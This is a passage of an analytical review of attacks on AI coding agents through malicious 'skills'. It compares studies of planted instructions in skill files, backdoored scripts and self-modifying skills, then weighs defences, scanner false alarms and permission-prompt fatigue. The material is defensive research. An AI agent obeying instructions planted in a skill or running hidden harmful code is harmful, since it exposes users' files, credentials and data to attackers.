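A dangerous set of skills that passes every scanner does no harm until an agent uses it, so there is also disagreement over how far users can rely on the agent's language model to refuse harmful steps. If a well-trained model refuses them, dangerous combinations of skills matter less, and a company might gain more from choosing a careful model than from analysing its skills. But a model can't refuse harmful steps hidden in code that it runs without reading.

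Two experiments seem to support opposite answers. In one, the outcome depended almost entirely on the choice of model. In the other, one of the strongest models was the easiest to exploit.

### When the user asks openly

Wang and colleagues, who built the pairwise checker, tested models on a combination that the checker rates as critical, in which two skills together can download a program, save it and run it. They put the text of real skills into each model's standing instructions, gave it a command shell with permission prompts off, and asked it directly to download and run a script. They gave each model the same request three times with each of three pairs of skills and counted the commands it issued, whether or not the download worked.

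Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the full sequence in all nine trials. Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight trials and refused in the other, and Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. The request and the skills were the same, so the difference came from the models.

Nine trials is a small sample, though. A model that complied a quarter of the time would have about a 7.5% chance of refusing nine times in a row. Sonnet 4.6 also did worse in an earlier set of trials, which covered three kinds of harm and described the skills only briefly. It issued forbidden tool calls in 10 of those 27 trials, compared with 4 of 27 for Haiku.

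Wang and colleagues then kept the request fixed and changed only the installed skills. They ran six models from other developers three times each and counted a model as complying if it agreed in its written answer.

| Installed skills | Models complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the risky pair | 11 or 12 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

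The risky pair didn't make the models more willing. This is good evidence that an open request matters more than the installed skills, at least for these six models, but it doesn't show that combinations are harmless. The models in this control had no tools, so installing a skill couldn't give them an ability they lacked. In the Claude trials, the command shell could download and run a script without any skill.

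The request also named the harmful action, so nobody had to mislead the model. In the phishing test by Li, Fu and colleagues, the user's request was vague, and the outcome did depend on which skills were installed.

### When the harm is in code

Feng and colleagues tested their SkillTrojan backdoors on agents that answered questions about health records by querying a database. The table gives their results for five commercial models.

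| Model | Correct answers, no trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5% | 54.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.7% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.7% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 86.6% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.3% | 97.2% |

Feng and colleagues attribute the pattern to how reliably each model completes the skill's normal workflow. The harm is a side effect of that workflow, so the attack doesn't require the model to comply with a harmful request. A weak model may fail to trigger the backdoor for the same reason it fails at the user's task. The weakest model in the study, the open-weight Qwen3-VL, fits this explanation. It answered 48.4% of questions correctly, and the attack succeeded 26.7% of the time.

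But this can't be the whole explanation. Sonnet 4.5 answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5.2, yet the attack worked on it far less often. A gap also appeared outside database queries, on a separate coding benchmark, where Sonnet 4.5's attack success rate stayed between 63.5% and 69.1% in four different agents, while GPT-5.1's stayed between 91.2% and 96.8%. Sonnet may follow a skill's prescribed steps less strictly, or it may sometimes notice something odd. We can't tell which from the attack success rate, because refusals and unfinished workflows both count as failed attacks.

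The team also adapted five older text-based attacks, which succeed only if the model chooses to call a separate harmful tool. None succeeded more than 58.3% of the time on GPT-5.2. Switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2 lowered the success rate of two attacks and raised that of the other three. The more capable model therefore didn't reliably show better judgement, even when it could choose whether to call the harmful tool.

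### Harmful instructions in a skill file

A model may also read a harmful instruction in SKILL.md that the user never wrote. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested this with *Skill-Inject*, a benchmark of 202 cases that each pair a planted instruction with an ordinary task. Pan and colleagues later used it to test SkillGuard.

Some of the instructions are harmful in any setting, such as encrypting the user's files and deleting the originals. In single attempts, agents carried out between 8.5% (Haiku 4.5) and 68.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini) of these. Whether other instructions are harmful depends on context. For example, uploading every edited presentation to a backup server is fine if the company has approved the server but leaks data otherwise. Without a policy to settle the matter, agents carried out between 41% and 79% of the context-dependent instructions. A warning in the system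 prompt generally lowered these rates but barely affected some models.

Schmotz and colleagues also compared instructions written in SKILL.md with versions that put the harmful step in a script. The script raised the success rate from 53.7% to 62.8% for the obviously harmful instructions and from 53.8% to 71.8% for the context-dependent ones. The model often ran the script without checking it.

### Why the studies don't conflict

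Three models appear in more than one of these studies. For the open request, the table counts the trials in which the model issued the full harmful sequence.

| Model | Open request | Obvious instruction in a skill file | Harm hidden in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 8.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 46.3% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 18.3% | 97.2% |

Haiku 4.5 was the most willing of the three Claude models when the user asked for harm, and the most resistant of all the models in *Skill-Inject* when the instruction came from a file. It may give much more weight to the user's own words. GPT-5.2 carried out 18% of the obvious instructions but ran the hidden code 97% of the time. The studies used different tasks and kinds of harm, so the exact gaps mean little, but the choice of tasks alone probably doesn't explain a difference that large.

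One formula can describe all three situations. Let e be the probability that the agent reaches the harmful material, d the probability that it then recognises the harm and declines, and c the probability that it otherwise completes the steps the attack needs. Then

P(harm) = e × (1 − d) × c

Wang and colleagues mainly measured d, because the harm in an open request is always visible to the model and downloading a script is easy. With well-hidden code, d is close to zero, so Feng and colleagues mainly measured e × c. Safety training can raise d, while making a model better at using skills tends to raise e and c. A new model can therefore be safer than the old one against harmful text but more dangerous with a backdoored script.

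### Results on 2026 models

*SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 879 attacks. In 687 of them, the poisoned skill is meant to cause harm in the first task that uses it. For those 687, the table gives success rates by where the attacker placed the harm, and the overall share in which the agent explicitly refused.

| Agent and model | Harm in a script | Harm in a document | Explicit refusal |
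|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 69.6% | 20.8% | 37.8% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 46.9% | 25.3% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| OpenCode, Qwen3.6 27B | 66.3% | 51.9% | 5.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 82.9% | 4.6% |

The Claude results are the clearest evidence that training against harmful text doesn't carry over to code. Opus 4.7 resisted harmful documents better than any other model in the table, but attacks in scripts succeeded against it more than three times as often as attacks in documents. The real gap may be larger, because the document column includes documents that send the agent to a new script. GPT-5.5 is an exception because it followed harmful documents so often that an attacker would gain nothing by moving the attack into code.

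Many attacks failed for reasons that had little to do with the model's judgement. In the other 192 attacks, the skill changes itself during one task and causes harm in a later one. These attacks succeeded against Opus 4.7 in only 9.4% of runs in Claude Code, but in 39.5% in another agent, OpenCode. Ning and colleagues also report success rates for only the runs in which the agent opened or ran the harmful file, which were 41.5% and 53.2%. Dividing each overall rate by the matching rate for these runs gives an estimate of e, the share of runs in which the agent reached the file. It was about 23% in Claude Code and 74% in OpenCode. Much of the apparent safety in Claude Code came from the agent rarely reaching the file. A company that tests a model in one agent can't assume the result will hold in another.

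*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) found something similar when it sorted failed attacks by cause. In 85% of the failures with a Gemini model and 77% with a Qwen model, the agent either never mentioned the harmful step or mentioned it without carrying it out. Attacks may fail this way less often as agents become more thorough.

Stronger models are sometimes more resistant. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) tested attacks spread over several skills and found Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the most resistant, with smaller models from the same developers more vulnerable. This reverses the SkillTrojan ranking. It may be because an attack across several skills depends more on the model's own choices, so its training has some chance to help. Attacks still succeeded 76.5% of the time against the most resistant model and 89.4% of the time on average.

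Later versions of these models may do better, but that isn't guaranteed. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, including against prompt injection.

### Defences for each carrier

The model's judgement is a defence against harmful text in a skill, but it works better when a second model checks the text first. In *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026) put a "guardian" model between the agent and its skill files. The guardian gives the agent a cleaned version of the text, either by filtering each file on request or by rewriting every skill in advance. With Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, *Skill-Inject* attacks succeeded 36.0% of the time. A general security policy in the system prompt reduced this to 26.6%, and a warning that named the exact attack reduced it to 23.0%.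 The guardian reduced it to 12.9% when filtering on request and 7.2% when rewriting in advance.

The guardian was the same model as the agent, so a model seems to be better at spotting a harmful instruction when that is its only job than when it is also trying to finish the user's task. The ranking of the two versions reversed in a test on 43 selected cases, where the attacker could try several phrasings of each instruction. Attacks succeeded in 81.4% of cases without a guardian, 39.5% with skills rewritten in advance and 18.6% with filtering on request.

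The guardian reads each file without access to the user's task, which limits what it can do about instructions that depend on context. Those instructions require a policy enforced by a program outside the model, such as Progent. Schmotz and colleagues similarly recommend treating skills as untrusted by default, limiting their access, and requiring authorisation for actions with external effects.

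When the harm is in a skill's code, defenses need to control the running program. In the main comparison of *SkillLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark for skills that change over time, even a valid call can run altered code. Pinning and sandboxing both help prevent this. The skill's own list of tools doesn't help, because even an accurate list doesn't limit what a script does once it runs, as Pandey and colleagues point out.

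*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a setting that replaces shell commands embedded in the text of user, project and plugin skills with a placeholder. An administrator could turn this on for skills that nobody has reviewed. Scripts that the model calls would still need a sandbox.

Content that a skill fetches later can be text or code, so it may need either kind of defence when it arrives. A guardian that rewrites skills in advance would have missed the page that AIR changed after people installed its skill. Filtering the page when the agent read it might have caught the new instruction, and a network allow-list could have stopped the script from sending anything out.

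A company that switches models should repeat its tests for harmful text, but it can keep its sandbox rules for skills' code.

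## What the defences cost in false alarms and lost function

A sandbox that stops a malicious script can also stop a legitimate one. A scanner may block a harmless package, and a joint check may warn about two skills that never exchange anything. Users face these problems all the time, whereas most will rarely or never install a malicious skill, so a defence that looks accurate in the laboratory can be a nuisance in practice.

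### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a share p of skills is malicious, and a detector flags a share d of the malicious skills and a share f of the harmless ones. The share of its alarms that are real is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

When the share of skills that are malicious (p) is tiny, even a low false-positive rate (f) can produce more false alarms than there are malicious skills.

Ji and colleagues report that SkillDetonate detects 87% of malicious skills (d) and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones (f). Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. A detector with SkillDetonate's rates would flag about 137 of them, along with about 1,964 harmless skills, so only 6.5% of its alarms would be real. The Snyk team confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984. The same detector would flag about 66 of those, along with about 78 harmless skills, so 46% of its alarms would be real. The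 percentage is lower for Liu and colleagues' collection because malicious skills are about twelve times rarer there.

These figures are only illustrations, because the rates come from different studies and tests. The 87% comes from real malicious skills, and the 2% comes from just three false alarms on a synthetic benchmark. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 5.7%. In the larger collection, 25% of alarms would be real at the lowest rate and 2% at the highest.

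The number of malicious skills is uncertain too. Pandey and colleagues point out that Liu and colleagues ran only 4.4% of the skills in their collection, so the count of 157 malicious skills may be too low. With Yang and colleagues' stricter count of 95, the share of alarms that are real falls to 4%.

Detecting more malware would hardly reduce the share of false alarms. In the larger collection, even if a detector caught all the malware, more than 92% of its alarms would still be false at the 2% false-positive rate. Cutting that rate to 0.2% would make 41% of the alarms real. For half to be real, the detector could flag only about one in every 720 harmless skills.

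The table applies the formula to four detectors. The rates for VirusTotal come from *MalSkillBench*, and those for skill-vetter and Cisco's scanner come from Yang and colleagues.

| Detector | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Real alarms, 157 in 98,380 | Real alarms, 76 in 3,984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 26% | 81% |
| SkillDetonate | 87% | 2% | 6.5% | 46% |
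| skill-vetter, Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 22% |
| Cisco with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 0.8% | 9% |

VirusTotal's alarms are the most believable, but it misses nearly four in five malicious skills.

### False-positive rates in different tests

A scanner's false-positive rate on one test is a poor guide to its rate on another. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, the scanner SkillFortify raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills that its developer had generated for the test. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which is a different benchmark from MalSkillBench, measured SkillFortify's false-positive rate at 49.9% on harmless skills from other sources.

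Cisco's scanner flagged only 1.1% of harmless skills in that benchmark, but it also detected only 2.5% of malicious ones. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), it flagged 33 of 60 harmless skills, and 40 of 60 when the researchers added a language model. Part of the difference between the two studies is probably due to how each team defined a flag. A low false-alarm rate can also mean that a scanner rarely flags anything. *SkillGate* reports 17 false alarms on 1,500 harmless files for its own detector and 11 for a competitor, but the competitor missed more than four in five malicious files.

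The same scanner can give different verdicts on the same skill. Yang and colleagues ran the model-based scanners three times with identical settings. On the skills that Liu and colleagues had originally labelled malicious, AI-Infra-Guard's verdict changed between runs for 64.3% and SkillSpector's for 57.4%. Both honest publishers and attackers could therefore get a blocked skill approved by submitting it again.

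Better instructions to the model can remove many false alarms. When Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions, its false alarms with GPT-5.4 fell from about 66 to 9 among 150 harmless skills. That is still a 6% false-alarm rate. For half the alarms in the larger collection to be real, the rate would have to be more than 40 times lower.

In a small self-report, *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran SkillSpector's fixed rules on the 107 skills, plugins and groups of settings that their firm, Workloft, uses or might install. They read all 276 high or critical findings and judged none malicious. Many came from documentation, test files and skills that quoted an attack to warn the agent about it. Blocking every item with a high or critical finding would have stopped 41 of the 107, although it would also have stopped nine of ten malicious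 skills they planted.

### SkillReact's measurement of ClawHub

Joint checks have far more items to examine, because every pair of skills could raise an alarm. Wang and colleagues measured how many pairs on ClawHub their pairwise checker, SkillReact, would flag. Of the 1,520 skills they managed to download, out of 5,128 listed, 869 had a forbidden combination of capabilities by themselves. The other 651 counted as individually safe and formed the 211,575 pairs mentioned earlier. SkillReact flagged 47,075 of those pairs, or 22.25%.

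A pair of skills can match several of SkillReact's ten forbidden combinations, and the flagged pairs produced 78,878 matches. Wang and colleagues sampled 20 matches for each combination, 200 in all. Two language models labelled each sampled match, and then a human reviewer decided whether both skills had the matched capabilities and whether the harm was plausible.

Between 5% and 45% of matches were valid, depending on the combination. File reading with outbound network access, which the expense and message skills combine, accounted for 43% of all matches, but only two of the 20 sampled were valid. Weighting each combination by how often it occurred, an estimated 18.2% of all matches were valid, with a 95% interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. Most of the invalid matches probably came from errors about what a skill could do. For example, SkillReact may count a sentence such as "no API keys needed"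 as evidence that a skill uses credentials.

The 18.2% applies to matches, not pairs. To estimate the share of pairs that are risky, Wang and colleagues multiply it by the share of pairs flagged:

0.2225 × 0.182 ≈ 0.0405

This gives 4.05% of all pairs, assuming a pair's matches are either all valid or all invalid. The same sample would imply 6.78% if each valid match belonged to a different pair, and the figure could be below 4.05% if the valid matches were concentrated in a few pairs. The estimate also depends on a single reviewer, who saw the models' labels first and accepted every label on which the two models agreed.

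A user with 20 individually safe skills has 190 pairs of skills. At these rates, SkillReact would flag about 42 of those pairs, of which about eight would be real risks and about 34 would be false alarms.

These figures are averages over a registry, but people choose skills that suit their work and may prefer established publishers. When Wang and colleagues kept only skills by authors with at least five, the share of pairs flagged fell to 17.95%. The calculation also leaves out the 57% of skills that fail SkillReact's check on their own, which users may well have installed.

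Six skills that only read files and seven that only send data would form 42 flagged pairs. The user wouldn't need 42 separate warnings, though, because one warning naming the two groups would give nearly the same information.

### Reading the context

SkillReact's capability matching raises more false alarms than methods that also take into account what skills are for and how data could pass between them. ChainGuard, one such method, passed 99.5% of harmless workflows in its developers' test.

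Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, rechecked alarms about single skills in context. Many skills are part of a larger project on GitHub, and behaviour that looks odd in isolation can make sense beside the project's code. For example, it isn't surprising that a skill in a database project reads a database password.

A study that collected 238,180 skills found that scanners rarely agreed on which ones to flag. Five scanners had all examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

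The researchers then rechecked a random sample of 2,887 cases in which both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analysis had rated a skill as a serious risk. A language model read parts of the skill file, the project's introduction and up to three other files, then judged whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious. A separate score covered the project's age, activity and popularity. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. The recheck cost about one cent per case, or a fifth of a cent when the provider could reuse stored parts of the prompt.

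This is an easy way to dismiss alarms, but nobody knows how many real attacks it also dismissed. Two reviewers inspected 18 of the flagged repositories and judged them all harmless. With such a small sample, as many as 15% of the flagged repositories could still be malicious.

The method also left out ClawHub, where the Snyk team found every malicious skill it confirmed, because ClawHub skills come without a GitHub repository to compare them with. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build a harmless-looking project around a malicious skill. An attacker could also get a skill accepted into a respected repository, as AIR did.

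### Prompts that users stop reading

An agent can ask the user to decide doubtful cases, but this works only if the user reads the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support an automatic alternative. But the decline within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue.

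Many users turn off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a Python script looks routine whatever the script contains, and a backdoored skill would produce this kind of prompt.

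Users who approve actions frequently can still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be supervising the work as a whole instead of each step. Anthropic's figures fit this explanation. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which are easier to judge than lines of code, but only 3% of individual requests.

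One solution is to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an 84% reduction in prompts, reported by Anthropic, from automatically approving actions inside a sandbox. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that tie each approval to the specific effect of an action. An agent completed all 97 harmless tasks with an average of 0.75 prompts per task, although the approvers were simulated. In the paper's model of fatigue, fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the dangerous actions.

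Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. Adding a slower second check reduced this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases.

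In a run of 200 calls, an 8.5% false-positive rate would mean about 17 false blocks. At 0.4%, the chance of at least one would still be 55% if the errors were independent. After a block, the agent usually only has to retry, because it is told the reason and can look for another way. However, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so it would presumably miss a backdoor inside a skill's script.

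### Tasks that fail under restriction

A restriction that is too tight often stops the agent from finishing the user's task. In the tests described earlier, SkillGuard lowered the share of tasks completed from 87.1% to 80.6%, and FIDES lowered it from 84% to 50% with an older model. Users face this loss of function on every run, but they benefit only when a skill attacks.

A simple calculation shows when the price is worth paying. Let q be the share of runs that involve an attack, a the reduction in attack success and t the reduction in task completion. If a successful attack costs H and a failed task costs L, the restriction is worthwhile when

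q × a × H > t × L

SkillGuard stopped blended-in attacks in 14.6% of runs and made 6.5% of tasks fail. If 0.16% of runs involved an attack, matching the share of malicious skills in the larger collection, a successful attack would have to do about 280 times as much harm as a failed task for SkillGuard to be worth using. The theft of a company's bank credentials could easily do that much harm, especially as users can retry many failed tasks. For a hobby project with no private data, SkillGuard might not be worth using.

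The result is rough because Pan and colleagues measured task completion during attacks, and the loss on ordinary runs may differ. The share of runs that involve an attack may also be very different from the share of malicious skills in a registry.

Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody must configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The configuration work grows with every skill a user adds. There seem to be no published figures on how often ordinary skills fail in a sandbox over weeks of real use.

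### Time and money as skills accumulate

The cost of scanning skills individually rises in step with their number, but the number of pairs rises much faster:

n(n − 1) / 2

Checking every pair of skills is quick with SkillReact's rules, but slow and expensive if a language model has to read each pair. The cheapest GPT-5.4 scan that Yang and colleagues tested took about 22 seconds and cost three cents per skill. If a pair took no longer than one skill, which is optimistic, the 190 pairs among 20 skills would take 68 minutes and cost about $6. The 4,950 pairs among 100 skills would take 30 hours and cost about $152.

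An agent can avoid most of this by checking in stages. If SkillReact's capability rule ran first and the model read only the 42 flagged pairs, checking 20 skills would take about 15 minutes and cost $1.30, but the model would not check any pairs the rule missed. Once an agent has checked its installed skills, it only needs to check pairs that include a new or updated one, which would take about seven minutes for the 21st skill.

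Using more tokens on a scan doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Among the 12 combinations of scanner and model that Yang and colleagues tested, those that used more were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

Paying people to review false alarms can easily cost more than running the scans. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each of the 1,964 false alarms in the first example, the registry would pay for about 164 hours of work. The Workloft scan took under six minutes, but someone then had to read 276 findings.

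### Data from real use

Better data could show which defences are worth their false alarms and lost function. If agent developers published anonymous counts of which skills people install together, researchers could estimate how many false warnings a typical user would see instead of relying on registry averages. Researchers would also need to audit a random sample of the skill pairs that SkillReact passed. Wang and colleagues audited only flagged pairs, so they couldn't measure how many risks SkillReact misses.

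Registries could measure false-positive rates on the skills they receive, at the threshold they use for blocking. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner wrongly flags fewer than one harmless skill in 720, a registry would need to scan about 2,200 harmless skills without a false alarm. Most of the tests described here used far fewer.

For sandboxes and permission rules, a company could randomly assign volunteers to stricter or looser settings for several weeks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares permission systems by how many required actions are completed, how many excessive actions are blocked, how often users are prompted and how long they spend intervening. A longer trial should also count the people who ask for exceptions or turn the protection off. To test whether users still read prompts, the company could occasionally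 show volunteers a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic did, but over months and while they work on their own projects.

The hardest numbers to get are how often installed skills attack in ordinary use and how much damage they do. Companies would have to report incidents, including those a defence stopped, and the number of runs without one. Each company could then use its own losses in the calculation. A payroll department might accept dozens of false alarms to prevent one theft, while a student with nothing sensitive on the machine might reasonably accept almost none.
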